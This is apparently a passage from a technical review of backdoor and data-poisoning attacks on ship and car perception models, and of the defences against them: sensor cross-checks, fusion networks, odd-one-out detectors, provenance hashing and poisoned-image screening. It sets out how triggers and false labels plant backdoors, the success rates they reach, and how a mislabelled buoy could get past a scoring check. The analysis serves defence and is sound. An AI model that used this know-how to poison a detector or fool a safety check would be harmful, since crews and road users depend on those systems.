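The spoofing test had the same outcome with one false signal, which again had no counterpart. With three, the false contacts still had an average score of 0.69 after the checks, and with five, 0.64. Walter and colleagues attribute the lower score with five signals to the additional information. But both scores are far worse than the score with one signal, perhaps because several false signals can corroborate one another. The study's reported "up to 100%" reduction for spoofing therefore applies only to the easiest case, a single false signal.

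Processing averaged 0.278 seconds with the checks and 0.098 seconds without them. A ship at 20 knots moves less than 2 metres in the additional 0.18 seconds, so the delay hardly matters for navigation. It could matter on a small onboard computer, because the researchers used a powerful graphics processor. However, they had not yet optimised their code. They also mention that an attacker could overload the system by filling the screen with contacts, but they did not test this.

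### From patches to poisoning

None of these experiments used a poisoned model. The claim about the mislabelled buoy comes from the discussion, where Walter and colleagues call it "plausible to infer" that the system could reduce the threat of poisoning.

The patch result can't replace that missing test, because the patches created false contacts where the radar showed nothing, while a mislabelled buoy has a real echo in the right place. The multisensor and position checks can therefore both raise the wrong label's score.

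Walter and colleagues give three reasons why a tanker-like trigger on a buoy would be unlikely to work: poisoning one sensor is not enough, the position has to agree with other sensors, and the radar contact has to resemble a tanker's. The buoy meets the second condition because it is physically there. The first reason holds only if another sensor contradicts the label, so detection depends mostly on comparing the radar contact's size with a tanker's. They report only the combined effect of all three checks, so their experiments don't show how often the size check alone is right.

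Related projects by the same group have not made the missing measurement. The University of Plymouth's *SAIMAS* project page describes work from July 2024 to March 2025 on the computers and networks that host a ship's AI rather than on the AI itself. In *Visualisation of cyber vulnerabilities in maritime human-autonomy teaming technology* (2025), Walter, Vineetha Harish and colleagues ran penetration tests on AI systems, remote control centres and autonomous vessels, and combined the results in a case study of what a serious attack could do.

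Tam's account of the project in *Securing our oceans* shows a warship that a detector classified as a person after someone had manipulated the image. Tam writes that combining radar, cameras and other sensors reduced errors and the risk of deliberate attacks, but gives no figures and describes no test on a poisoned model.

### A worked score for the mislabelled buoy

The scoring rules let a reader calculate what would happen to the buoy. Suppose the poisoned camera model labels the buoy "tanker" with a confidence of 0.8, every adjustment is 0.3, and the buoy passes the first two checks but fails the size check. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from Walter and colleagues.

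The study presents two versions of the calculation as equivalent. The step-by-step algorithm limits the score to between 0 and 1 after every check, while the closed formula adds up all the adjustments and applies the limit once at the end.

| Stage | Result | Step-by-step score | Running total in the closed formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera model | "tanker" | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Multisensor check | pass | 1.0 | 1.1 |
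| Position check | pass | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Size check | fail | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Final score | | 0.7 | 1.0 |

With the closed formula, the false tanker gets the highest possible score, the same as a real tanker that passes every check. The operator would have no sign that the size check had failed. The step-by-step version reduces the score only to 0.7, which is still a fairly confident detection.

The final score is lower if the multisensor check also compares classes and the buoy fails because nothing else supports the label "tanker". The score then drops from 0.8 to 0.5, rises to 0.8 after the position check, and returns to 0.5 after the size check. Both versions give 0.5 in this case because the total never exceeds 1. The interpretation of "sufficiently match" therefore changes the final score here by 0.2 or 0.5, depending on the version.

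The order of the checks matters too. In the step-by-step version, a contact that starts at 0.8 and fails only the multisensor check or only the position check still ends at 1.0, because passing the later checks restores the lost points. Only a failure in the last check affects the final score. If a developer put the size check first, the buoy would finish at 1.0.

A larger penalty for the wrong size could push the buoy's score below 0.3, the threshold at which these detectors normally discard a contact. The penalty would have to exceed 0.7 in the step-by-step version and 1.1 in the closed formula. But one mistaken size estimate could then remove a real tanker from view, which is a worse error than leaving a false one on the screen.

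The scoring rules also don't specify whether a size mismatch should lower the score of the camera's contact, the radar's contact or both. If it lowers both, the poisoned label reduces confidence in the radar's genuine echo of the buoy. Displaying "tanker label conflicts with radar size" as a separate warning would avoid most of these problems, because passing other checks could not cancel it.

### What a check on the label would need

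As described, the size check compares AIS with radar and doesn't use the camera's label. A buoy without an AIS transmitter supplies no dimensions to compare. To catch the wrong label, a developer would have to add a table of expected sizes for each class, so that the system could compare the radar contact with the range of lengths expected for a "tanker".

The camera can help estimate an object's size even when its model is poisoned, as long as the model still draws an accurate box. An object's width is roughly its distance times the angle it spans in the picture, in radians. If the box spans 0.01 radians and the radar puts the object 300 metres away, the object is about 3 metres wide, far too narrow for a tanker even when seen from the bow. This method uses the radar only for distance, which it measures directly, and doesn't need the size of the echo.

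A missing AIS message could be further evidence. Reifschneider (2026) notes in *When appearance and motion disagree* that international rules require larger ships, but not small craft, to carry AIS. The multisensor check could therefore penalise a "tanker" that sends no AIS messages. An attacker could send a false AIS message for the tanker, but this would recreate the combination that the original size check was meant to catch.

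A size check would not catch a poisoned model if the wrong class had roughly the right size, as it might if the model called an attacker's speedboat a fishing boat. Reifschneider examines this problem for shore cameras that guard a port against uncrewed attack boats, and describes the Plymouth system as "presence-based fusion", a kind of check that a detected but mislabelled boat would pass.

Reifschneider first tried to cause such labels with printed-style patches on images of attack boats. The patches hid the boats from the camera model in up to 29% of attempts, but none of the 420 configurations changed the label to a harmless class. This doesn't rule out the attack at sea, because the image sets were small and earlier research on cars succeeded in changing labels more than 90% of the time. It does suggest that a wrong label may be harder to produce with a run-time patch than with a backdoor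 trained into the model for that purpose.

The rest of Reifschneider's study assumes that the camera gives a harmless label, because of either a disguise or a successful attack, and compares that label with the boat's motion. The normal limits for each class of vessel came from a week of AIS data recorded off the United States. For recreational boats, the limits were 21.9 knots for speed and 10.9 knots for closing rate, which is how fast a boat nears the protected site. Each test used a recorded approach by an ordinary vessel, with the last part replaced by a simulated attack. AIS tracks stood in for radar throughout, and the study assumed that the system had matched every track to the right camera contact.

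The closing-rate check flagged 94–95% of boats labelled recreational that turned straight towards the site from within 4 nautical miles at 15 to 20 knots. The speed check flagged about 12% of them. Together, the two checks raised false alarms on 4.9% of ordinary encounters, but on 12.3% of those with recreational boats. An attacker could also avoid most alarms by approaching at an angle. A boat travelling at 20 knots, 60 degrees off the direct line, closes at only about 10 knots, and the two checks together flagged 27% of these approaches.

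These are measured results for a check that compares a camera label with motion, and the Plymouth study has no such results. But the label contributed less than the design suggests. When Reifschneider replaced the separate limits with one limit for all classes, the closing-rate check still flagged 90–91% of the same attacks. Most of the alarms came from motion that was unusual for any small vessel near the site. The label mattered more for sailing boats, where the separate limit caught all nine simulated attacks and the shared limit caught none, though the nine came from only five recorded trips.

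Checking motion would probably not reveal the buoy either. Both checks flag vessels that move too fast for their class, and a moored buoy moves as little as a tanker at anchor. A vessel mislabeled as a buoy should be easier to catch, since an object approaching at 15 knots is plainly not a buoy. But Reifschneider's system would need an extra rule to catch it, because the system has no model of normal motion for navigation aids and does not assess them.

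## The case that adding a sensor is not a defence

The Plymouth system gives each sensor its own detector and then compares the results. Many newer systems, particularly on cars, instead feed all the sensors into one fusion network, because this usually makes detection more accurate. The extra sensor does not necessarily protect such a network, because the vehicle acts on the network's combined answer, and a single corrupted input can be enough to make that answer wrong. He, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Object Detection Modality into Visual Language Model for Enhanced Autonomous Driving*, suggest that if their driving model also took in LiDAR, an attack that poisoned only the part processing pictures would not affect the LiDAR part. They did not test this. The LiDAR part might well be unaffected, but the combined answer could still be wrong.

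### How training teaches a network to discount correct LiDAR data

Chaturvedi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *BadFusion*, write out the training objective for a poisoned network that takes in both camera and LiDAR data. It has the same two sums as the objective for a poisoned camera model, but each example now has two inputs:

total loss = Σ L(f(l, c), y) over the clean examples + Σ L(f(l, c′), y′) over the poisoned examples

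Here l is the LiDAR data, c is the camera image, c′ is that image with a trigger added, y is the true annotation and y′ is the false one. Both sums use genuine LiDAR data.

Suppose the training data contain 850 ordinary cars with correct boxes, and 150 cars with a coloured sticker and boxes that are much too small. The two groups look alike in the LiDAR data. A network that took every car's size from the LiDAR would fit only 850 of the 1,000 annotations. It could fit all of them by drawing a small box whenever a car had a sticker and using the LiDAR size otherwise. Training therefore rewards the network for discounting the LiDAR data whenever a sticker is present. It still uses the LiDAR properly in ordinary scenes, so its test scores don't reveal the problem.

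The output doesn't reveal the poisoning either, because the network produces only one box, with no separate LiDAR result to compare it with. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) point out a related problem in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*. A fusion network learns weights in training that determine how much it relies on each sensor, and developers cannot query those weights before deployment.

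### BadFusion

Chaturvedi and colleagues tested the idea on KITTI, a standard collection of street scenes with matching camera and LiDAR data. They trained on 3,712 scenes and tested on 3,769. In 15% of the training data, they added a 15-by-15-pixel square to the cars in the camera images and shrank the annotated boxes by 75%. They left the LiDAR data untouched. In this scenario, the attacker can alter the data but does not control the training or know the network's design.

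The three attacked networks, MVX-Net, Focals Conv-F and EPNet, all attach camera features to LiDAR points. For each point, the network finds the matching spot in the picture and takes the features from there. LiDAR points are sparse, so this step skips most of the picture. The networks usually sampled only 25 to 35 of the trigger's 225 pixels, and not the same ones each time. A network could therefore receive different parts of a detailed pattern in training and in use.

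BadFusion works around this by placing the square on the part of the car where LiDAR points are densest, so that more of its pixels get through. The square is also a single solid colour, so it doesn't matter which pixels those are. On the road, an attacker would not have the victim's LiDAR data, so BadFusion trains a detector to predict the dense area from the camera image alone.

They compared their attack with three older ones: one by Chan and colleagues, one by Luo and colleagues, and one they adapted from an attack on image classifiers. The table gives the attacks' success rates at shrinking boxes. The study defines this rate loosely, but it appears to be the share of triggered cars whose boxes came out smaller.

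| Fusion network | Three older attacks | BadFusion | Accuracy on ordinary scenes, clean model | Accuracy on ordinary scenes, BadFusion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVX-Net | 39%, 47%, 49% | 95.3% | 93.8 | 88.7 |
| Focals Conv-F | 5%, 7%, 8% | 90.5% | 94.8 | 95.1 |
| EPNet | 6%, 92%, 95% | 92.4% | 94.4 | 95.7 |

(The study's text gives 94.3% for EPNet, but in its table that figure belongs to a version in which the attacker has the LiDAR data.)

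The results for the older attacks give some support to trusting fusion. On Focals Conv-F, those attacks almost never worked. On MVX-Net they seemed to work about half the time, but the network had learned to draw small boxes whether or not the trigger was present. Its accuracy on ordinary scenes fell to between 19 and 65, which any developer would notice.

EPNet does not fit that reading well. Two of the three older attacks succeeded on it more than 90% of the time, and one did slightly better than BadFusion. Chaturvedi and colleagues attribute this to the way EPNet blends neighbouring pixels when it extracts image features, which preserves more of the trigger. So the other two networks probably resisted the older attacks because they lost most of the trigger, rather than because the LiDAR data contradicted the false boxes. When enough of the trigger got through, correct LiDAR data did not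 stop the attack on any of the three networks.

Common defences hardly helped against BadFusion. The attack still succeeded 95% of the time on MVX-Net when the pictures were JPEG-compressed, and adding noise to them also made little difference.

The attack was sensitive to its settings, though. Its success rate on MVX-Net fell to 62% with a trigger of 20 by 20 pixels at the same poisoning rate, and to 80% with a pattern that was not quite a solid colour. The researchers added all the triggers to the pictures digitally. On a real car, a sticker would have to fall within a dense area of the victim's LiDAR data while both vehicles were moving.

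### Shrunken and vanished cars, but no changed classes

In BadFusion, Chaturvedi and colleagues made MVX-Net shrink its boxes and, in a separate attack, made cars vanish from its output. The vanishing attack had success rates of 90% and 95% for two ways of falsifying the annotations. They did not try to make the network call a car something else, the kind of error in the buoy example.

*MOBA* (Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues, 2025), a later study with the same lead author, poisoned the LiDAR data instead and left the camera images in the training set unchanged. The trigger was an 8-by-12-inch metal plate covered with highly reflective titanium dioxide paint and disguised as a "Baby on Board" sign. The team trained MVX-Net on simulated versions of the plate, then tested it on about 500 real recordings of a car with the plate on its rear window. The attack again aimed to shrink the predicted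 boxes, and it succeeded 95.9% of the time. The same network therefore failed whether the poison was in the camera data or the LiDAR data.

*Mirage* (Parsons and Li, 2026) compares these two attacks with two earlier ones on LiDAR detectors and classifies none of the four as able to make a detector report an object as a class the attacker chooses. Parsons and Li's own attack does this to a detector that uses only LiDAR. They added a cluster of points to cars in 16 training scenes and left every label correct. When they added the cluster to people in test scenes, the detector reported 63% of the pedestrians and 83% of the cyclists as cars.

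Part of that success had little to do with careful design, since a ball of random points, used in the same way, made the detector label 29% of pedestrians and 55% of cyclists as cars. Poisoning also lowered the detector's accuracy on ordinary scenes by about 6 percentage points, which a developer might notice. Parsons and Li inserted the points digitally and did not attack a fusion network.

The false annotation y′ could change an object's class to "tanker" instead of changing its box, because the training objective allows either. The argument about the 850 and 150 cars would still apply. BadFusion therefore makes it reasonable to predict that a poisoned fusion network could classify a buoy as a tanker despite a correct radar echo, but the paper did not demonstrate this.

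### Disturbing one sensor after training

Run-time attacks are another way to test how much a single input can sway a fusion network. They show whether correct data from one sensor will outweigh bad data from another in a network trained on clean data. They don't involve poisoned training data, so they cannot show what a network would learn from it.

Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, attacked six camera-LiDAR networks through the camera alone. This should have been the harder route, because LiDAR contributes more to such networks, and LiDAR-only versions do much better than camera-only ones. Across all the models tested, including one camera-only model, a patch on an object still cut its average detection score from 0.73 to 0.16. In two of the fusion networks, a patch on the road or a wall could also hide objects that had no patch on them, and it lowered mean average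 precision from 82.4 to 35.3. The patch's effect spreads through the network's layers and contaminates the features shared between sensors.

Radar matters more than LiDAR for ships, and the main evidence on radar comes from Zhou and colleagues, who tested five camera-radar networks on nuScenes, a large driving dataset. Two of the networks detect objects and three estimate distances. They disturbed the camera with three kinds of ordinary blur, four kinds of motion blur, and an extra lens that distorts the picture. They disturbed the radar in three ways, by falsifying distances, adding false points and deleting real ones. They always left one sensor intact.

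The table shows the change from each network's undisturbed result. For object detectors, this is the change in mean average precision. For the other networks, it is the change in average distance error, so a higher number is worse.

| Network | Strongest vertical motion blur on camera | Radar distances wrong by 200% | 70% of radar points deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT (objects) | −25% | −4% | −3% |
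| CRN (objects) | −25% | −8% | −3% |
| RC-PDA (distance) | +175% | +21% | +4% |
| Cam&mmWave (distance) | +412% | +13% | +3% |
| DORN (distance) | +333% | +17% | +2% |

Even the distance-estimating networks became several times worse when the camera image was blurred and only slightly worse when most of the radar points were missing, although one would expect them to rely on radar. In many of the tests, moderate blur reduced performance nearly as much as severe blur.

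The 25% figure may understate the loss for object detection. At full strength, seven of the eight camera disturbances lowered RADIANT's score to between 0.270 and 0.272. Zhou and colleagues altered only the front camera's pictures, while the cars in nuScenes carry six cameras. Such similar scores would make sense if the front camera had become useless and the remaining score came from the other five.

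Zhou and colleagues attribute the imbalance to how these networks use radar. Camera images are dense and the radar data in nuScenes are sparse, so the networks learn to depend on the camera. In the object-detection networks, the camera features usually propose the objects, and the network then keeps only the radar points that match a proposal and gives less weight to those in which it has little confidence. This filtering is why false radar points do so little harm. It can also discard a correct echo that doesn't match a camera proposal, whereas a cross-check would treat that mismatch as a warning.

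These disturbances were fairly crude and occurred at run time. Blur hides information but does not push the network towards a chosen answer as a backdoor would. The result also might not carry over fully to ships, because marine radar produces a much fuller picture than the scattered radar points in nuScenes, and a network trained on it could learn to rely on radar more.

Fusion does help against some disturbances. *COMMIT* (2024) calculates a guaranteed minimum performance for a camera-LiDAR network when an attacker transforms the scene within set limits, for example by rotating an object. Fusion networks improved on single-sensor models by 53% against rotation. Whether a second sensor helps depends on the disturbance and on what the network has learned to rely on.

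### A network that looks for the odd one out

Some researchers accept this criticism of ordinary fusion but think better training can fix the problem. In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) added a small network to identify the input that does not fit with the others. The three inputs in their KITTI version are a camera picture, a distance map from LiDAR, and a second distance map calculated from a pair of cameras.

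A separate part of the model, the feature extractor, turns each input into features z₁, z₂ and z₃. The odd-one-out network o takes all three and gives four probabilities that add up to 1. Three of them are the probabilities that the picture, the LiDAR map or the stereo map has been altered, and the fourth is the probability that all the inputs are sound. Training minimises the average of

−[log o(z₁, z₂, z₃)₄ + log o(z₁*, z₂, z₃)₁ + log o(z₁, z₂*, z₃)₂ + log o(z₁, z₂, z₃*)₃]

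An asterisk marks features from an input that the researchers deliberately altered. The subscript outside each bracket selects the probability the network gives to the correct answer. The term is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so confident mistakes receive the largest penalties.

The model then uses these probabilities to decide how to combine the features:

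combined features = o₁e₁ + o₂e₂ + o₃e₃ + o₄e₄

Here e₁ leaves out the picture, e₂ the LiDAR map, and e₃ the stereo map, while e₄ combines all three. Suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.94 to an altered picture and 0.02 to each of the other three possibilities. Then e₁ supplies 94% of the result, and the picture can influence only the remaining 6%.

Yang and colleagues attacked one input at a time, with full knowledge of the defence. The table gives the average precision for detecting cars, out of 100. The last column is for models that never received the attacked input, so it shows roughly the best result we could expect from a defence.

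| Altered input | Ordinary fusion | With odd-one-out network | Without the attacked input |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5 | 90.6 | – |
| Camera picture | 14.3 | 85.1 | 90.4 |
| LiDAR map | 1.6 | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| Stereo map | 3.6 | 89.8 | 92.8 |

Ordinary fusion failed almost completely when one input was altered, although the other two were always correct. Averaging the inputs' features did no better. With the odd-one-out network, the model kept most of its accuracy, though its accuracy on unaltered data fell by about 3 points. The network correctly identified the altered input in 94% to 98% of cases and recognised unaltered data as sound in 96%. It required little extra training because the researchers left the large feature extractors unchanged and trained only about 3% of the model.

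A second version was closer to a cross-check. It compared the boxes and confidence scores from separate single-sensor detectors rather than features. This was somewhat less accurate than comparing features and misclassified unaltered data as altered about twice as often, but it still identified the altered input correctly in 87% to 94% of cases and recognised unaltered data in 92%.

### Why the odd-one-out network may miss poison

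The defence needs at least three inputs, because with only two, a disagreement does not show which one is wrong. A camera and a radar would therefore not be enough. Even the three inputs in the KITTI test were not fully independent, because the picture and the stereo map both came from cameras. A digital attack can change one without changing the other, but a painted object in front of the vehicle might affect both.

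Poisoned training data raise a more basic problem. The first term of the loss trains the odd-one-out network to treat every unaltered training example as consistent. If an attacker has already added pictures with a trigger, those pictures count as unaltered, so the network learns to accept the trigger alongside ordinary LiDAR data. Yang and colleagues avoided this by starting with feature extractors they had trained on clean data, but an operator who suspects poisoning cannot assume their own extractors were trained on clean data.

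An odd-one-out network trained later, on trustworthy data, might still detect that the features of a "tanker" do not match a small object in the LiDAR data. Yang and colleagues did not test this, and their attacks were small digital changes to the inputs.

Work since 2022 has mostly made run-time defences stronger or easier to guarantee. Li and colleagues describe a finding that training a fusion network to resist attacks on one sensor can make it more vulnerable through another, so developers have to train against attacks on all of them. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (2025) goes further by measuring how vulnerable each input is and adjusting the training to balance them. *MMCert* (2024) presents the first defence for such models with a mathematical guarantee that performance will not fall below a calculated level if the attacker changes no more than a set number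 of elements in each input. The guarantee covers changes to a trained model's inputs, so it does not cover wrong behaviour the model learned in training.

*Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) describes how bad data from one sensor can contaminate the features a network shares between sensors, and proposes a design that keeps the camera usable when LiDAR data are missing or damaged.

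Khan and Islam (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and listed the lack of defences that use consistency between sensors as a major gap. The odd-one-out network is an earlier attempt at such a defence, but there is little sign that it has led to a tested defence against poisoning.

Zhou and colleagues propose consistency checks for camera-radar networks, though they have not evaluated any. One of their suggestions compares the distances that the two sensors report:

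disagreement = |d_c − d_r| ÷ (σ_c + σ_r + ε)

The distances from the camera and the radar are d_c and d_r, their uncertainties are σ_c and σ_r, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the camera puts an object at 310 metres, give or take 20, and the radar puts it at 300, give or take 1, the disagreement is only about 0.5. The formula does not include the class label. The other comparisons that Zhou and colleagues suggest concern position and motion, so a stationary buoy that the camera part mislabels as a tanker but locates correctly would pass them all.

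### Why the argument does not reach separate cross-checks

BadFusion depends on a single network receiving both the trigger and the LiDAR data. A separate LiDAR detector would never receive the trigger. Even if its developers trained it on the same falsified annotations, 85% of cars would still have correct boxes, and nothing in the LiDAR data would distinguish them from the 15% with small ones. The correct boxes should largely outweigh the small ones, as happens with wrong labels that have no trigger. The LiDAR detector would then report a car of roughly the right size, and comparing its output with the poisoned network's would expose the shrunken box.

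Chaturvedi and colleagues did not run that comparison, so this is still a prediction. It is fairly safe for the two effects they produced, because LiDAR measures size directly and a vanished car would still return points. Wrong labels are harder to catch, because the second sensor must provide evidence about the object's class.

The run-time studies also leave open whether comparing two finished answers would catch an attack. Cheng and colleagues aimed their attack at networks that combine inputs or features, and none of the five networks that Zhou and colleagues tested produces two finished answers and compares them. These studies are strong evidence that a fusion network is not safe just because one of its inputs is correct. The closest evidence for a system that keeps the answers separate is the second version of the odd-one-out test, in which the comparison usually found the altered input.

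A system that kept the camera and LiDAR detections separate and raised an alarm at every mismatch would be unusable, because the two sensors often disagree even when nobody is attacking. Cao and colleagues ran separate camera and LiDAR detectors on the same nuScenes scenes and checked which of 187,544 real objects each one found. The camera detector was the only one to find 9% of the objects and the LiDAR detector was the only one to find 22%, so the two disagreed about 31%. The LiDAR detector had particular trouble with small objects. The camera detector was the only one to find 17% of traffic cones, compared with 3% of trucks.

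A developer can use fusion and still run a cross-check. Zhou and colleagues suggest running a camera-only path and a mainly radar-based path beside the fused one, so that a vehicle can switch between them when a sensor fails. A cross-check could also compare the outputs of these paths. The paths would need separately trained models, because a camera-only path that shared a poisoned encoder with the fusion network could repeat the same wrong label, and the two would then agree.

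## The case for finding the poison before deployment

If the models are trained separately, a cross-check can flag a wrong label, but only after the camera model has produced one. The boat in the Plymouth trial behaved normally until the trigger came into view. With radar on board, it could have sailed for a year without the backdoor causing a disagreement. A long record of agreement between camera and radar is therefore poor evidence that the camera model has no backdoor.

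A developer looking for the poison before deployment has more time than a crew does once the model is in use. The attacker chooses when the trigger appears, and may choose a crowded channel where the crew has a minute to react. The false labels are in the training files before the model exists, so the developer can spend weeks looking for them. A buyer who never sees the files can still examine the finished model.

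### Keeping a record of where the data came from

The US National Security Agency wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance recommends computing a cryptographic hash of the data, a short code that changes if anything in a file changes. A signed database records every revision, and people can add entries but not alter old ones. The developer verifies the database before each training run. If the check fails, the developer stops the training and finds out what changed.

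This would have made the Plymouth attack harder, because the malicious software changed pictures and labels after the developers had stored them. It also helps with pictures from the web. Many large public collections are only lists of web addresses, so anyone who buys an expired address can replace the picture behind it. The NSA guidance says that about $1,000 often buys enough control of a collection to poison it effectively, and sometimes $60 is enough. If the curators published a hash for each picture, a developer who downloaded a replaced one would notice the mismatch.

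But a matching hash proves only that a file is unchanged. In the scenario where pirates publish a poisoned set of ship pictures, every hash would match because the pictures were bad from the start. The guidance therefore suggests that buyers also ask suppliers for a formal certificate, but this covers only data that the supplier knows to be compromised. The guidance also notes that subtle edits are harder to stop when they look valid to a human reviewer. To catch poisoning that these checks miss, it recommends searching the data for anomalies before training.

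### AutoDetect and the military vehicle pictures

In *AutoDetect* (2025), Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tried searching for poison in military images. They wanted a quick way to tell, without access to the detector, whether a data set might be compromised. Large public collections of military images are scarce, so they assembled their own, MilCivVeh, which has 1,456 images from public sources and 2,438 annotated objects in three classes: civilian car, military truck and military tank.

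They began by checking whether poisoning worked on these pictures at all. They adapted the BadDet attack that changes the class of every object in a picture, and made "military truck" the false class. The patch was slightly transparent:

altered region = 0.2 × original picture + 0.8 × patch

The researchers tried nine patch sizes, from 10 to 50 pixels wide, and trained two detectors from the YOLO family on the resulting data. The table gives the range across patch sizes. F1 is a score out of 100 that falls when a detector misses objects or reports them wrongly.

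| Detector | Pictures poisoned | F1 on clean pictures | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | none | 94.2 | – |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 77.4–86.0 | 17–29% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 62.0–75.1 | 35–52% |
| YOLOv10 | none | 94.9 | – |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 87.9–92.2 | 5–10% |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 79.9–86.1 | 17–39% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 64.6–76.7 | 37–50% |

The attacker had to poison 40% of the pictures to succeed about half the time, and at that level the detector was so bad at ordinary pictures that its developer would surely have noticed. Often, the poisoned detectors also mistook objects for trucks at least as frequently in clean pictures as in pictures with the patch. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that the false labels, rather than the patch, probably caused most of the errors. If so, the detectors hardly learned a backdoor. Up to two in five tanks in their training data were labelled "truck",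 and because the detectors had not linked those labels to the patch, they became less reliable at recognising tanks in general.

The original BadDet tests on everyday photographs did better with 30% of the pictures poisoned, so the small size of MilCivVeh may be part of the explanation. Either way, ordinary testing would have caught this attack. Searching for patches matters more when an attack leaves the clean score intact.

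AutoDetect uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then tries to rebuild it. The researchers trained one on COCO. It learns to rebuild ordinary scenes, so a strange patch should come out badly. The method measures the error at each pixel and averages it over every square of 25 by 25 pixels in a picture of 320 by 320. It then takes the square with the largest average error, e, and flags the picture if

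Φ((e − μ) ÷ σ) > t

Here μ and σ are the mean and spread of the errors in a set of clean pictures, and Φ converts the result into a percentile. The user chooses the threshold t, and the researchers suggest at least 0.95.

The test set contained each picture twice, once clean and once with a 25-pixel patch at a random position. The table gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a poisoned picture scores as more suspicious than a clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5.

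| Pictures | AutoDetect | TRACE | PAD | PaDiM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MilCivVeh | 0.941 | not tested | 0.902 | 0.538 |
| COCO | 0.965 | 0.924 | 0.633 | 0.637 |
| VOC2007 | 0.970 | 0.939 | 0.725 | 0.555 |

PAD locates patches to remove them, and was so slow that the researchers ran it on only part of the two larger collections. PaDiM finds defects in factory products. Three other methods for finding factory defects did no better than chance on COCO, probably because they rely on pictures being nearly identical except for the defect. TRACE tests pictures by running them through a detector, and its scores come from its developers' own paper.

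The comparison favored AutoDetect because the squares it averaged over were exactly the size of the patch, which a real defender would not know. With the same 25-pixel squares, the AUROC on COCO fell to 0.802 for a 20-pixel patch and 0.503 for a 10-pixel one. A 10-pixel patch covers only 16% of the square, so averaging dilutes its error. Smaller squares helped, but even 10-pixel squares reached only 0.632 on the smallest patch. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that such small patches could poison a model. But in their own attack tests, the 10-pixel patch had the highest success rate of any size against YOLOv10 at 30% poisoning, although the false labels may explain that too.

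The patch's appearance also mattered. A checkerboard was the easiest to find, and a picture of a banana with a white border was the hardest. A trigger that belongs in the scene, such as a painted sign on a hull, might be even harder to find.

Test sets that are half poisoned also make any method look better than it would in practice. Suppose AutoDetect misclassifies 5% of both clean and poisoned pictures, in line with its 95% accuracy on VOC2007, and an attacker has poisoned 100 pictures out of 10,000. It would flag 95 of the poisoned pictures and 495 clean ones. That is tolerable before deployment, since someone can look through 590 pictures in an afternoon, but the same error rate at sea would constantly interrupt a crew. The method also needs some pictures known to be clean, but 99 were enough for MilCivVeh. The researchers did not remove the flagged pictures and train a detector on the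 rest, so it isn't clear whether the few poisoned pictures AutoDetect missed would still plant a backdoor.

### Asking whether the picture fits its label

AutoDetect ignores the labels. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *VDC*, ignore the trigger instead and look for pictures that don't match what their labels say. A language model writes questions that follow from the label. For "airplane", one question is whether the object is designed to fly. A second model, which can interpret images, looks at the picture and answers. The score is

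s = answers that fit the label ÷ questions asked

and the method discards the picture if s is below 0.5. If a buoy had the label "tanker" and only one of six answers fitted, its score would be 0.17.

On three sets of pictures with six kinds of trigger, the method found on average 98.7% to 99.9% of the poisoned pictures and wrongly discarded 1.6% to 4.1% of the clean ones. The weakest result came from the set of ten dog breeds, which is probably the closest of the three tasks to telling one ship from another. Several older methods did well on some triggers and failed on others because they look for traces that the trigger leaves. When Zhu and colleagues trained new models on one of the cleaned sets, the average attack success rate fell from 98% to 1.6%, and accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed at about 93%.

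These were image classifiers with one label per picture. For a detector, the method would have to check each box, and a ship several miles away may fill too few pixels to identify. The second model also uses the same photograph that the annotator labelled, so if haze or distance makes a buoy hard for the annotator to recognise, the model will have difficulty too.

### Comparing each training label with radar and AIS

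A second sensor avoids that problem. A ship that records training pictures can also record its radar and the AIS messages it receives. The developer can then check every "tanker" label against the other records from the same moment. A real tanker should have a radar echo, and usually an AIS message with a tanker's type code and length. The developer can also calculate the object's width as the ship would at sea, using the annotated box instead of the detector's. If a "tanker" turns out to be 3 metres wide, its label is false.

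Checking training labels against a second sensor is the same comparison as the run-time cross-check, but a developer can do it without waiting for a trigger to appear, because a poisoned label is false as soon as the attacker writes it. Timing also matters less, since the developer can use an AIS message that arrived well after the image.

No published study seems to have tested this idea on poisoned ship data, but researchers already match images with AIS to make labels. Gülsoylu, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Image and AIS Data Fusion Technique for Maritime Computer Vision Applications*, estimate each ship's distance and bearing from the camera image and use them to find its AIS message, which adds the ship's type, size, speed and direction. *Real-time Ship Recognition and Georeferencing for the Improvement of Maritime Situational Awareness* (2024) describes 3,505 images annotated in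 a similar way, with no more than 100 milliseconds between image and message. Liu and colleagues' NavEYE data come closer to what a label check would need, because each sample has a video frame, radar and AIS from the same moment, and people have reviewed which contacts belong together.

AIS has many gaps, however. In *Ship Detection in SAR Images with Human-in-the-Loop* (2024), which used satellite radar images, AIS accounted for only 2,014 of 3,783 ships, mostly because coverage was incomplete or ships weren't transmitting. *xView3-SAR* (2022) also reports that the images and AIS messages don't coincide in time, and that one message can fit several vessels. *Enhancing Maritime Domain Awareness using Latent Space Representations* (2026) started with 3,250 vessels from matched satellite and AIS data and kept 2,010 after manual checking and filtering, including checks for ships that appeared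 in a different place from their AIS position. A camera on a ship with its own AIS receiver should have fewer problems with timing and coverage.

A missing AIS message is weaker evidence of a false label when many real ships also lack one. Suppose a training set has 1,000 real tankers and 100 buoys labelled "tanker", and none of the buoys sends AIS. If 5% of the real tankers lack a message, the developer finds 150 unmatched "tankers", and two thirds of them are buoys. If 47% lack one, as in the satellite pictures, the developer finds about 570, and fewer than one in five is a buoy. The developer would then have to rely mainly on the width calculation to pick out the buoys.

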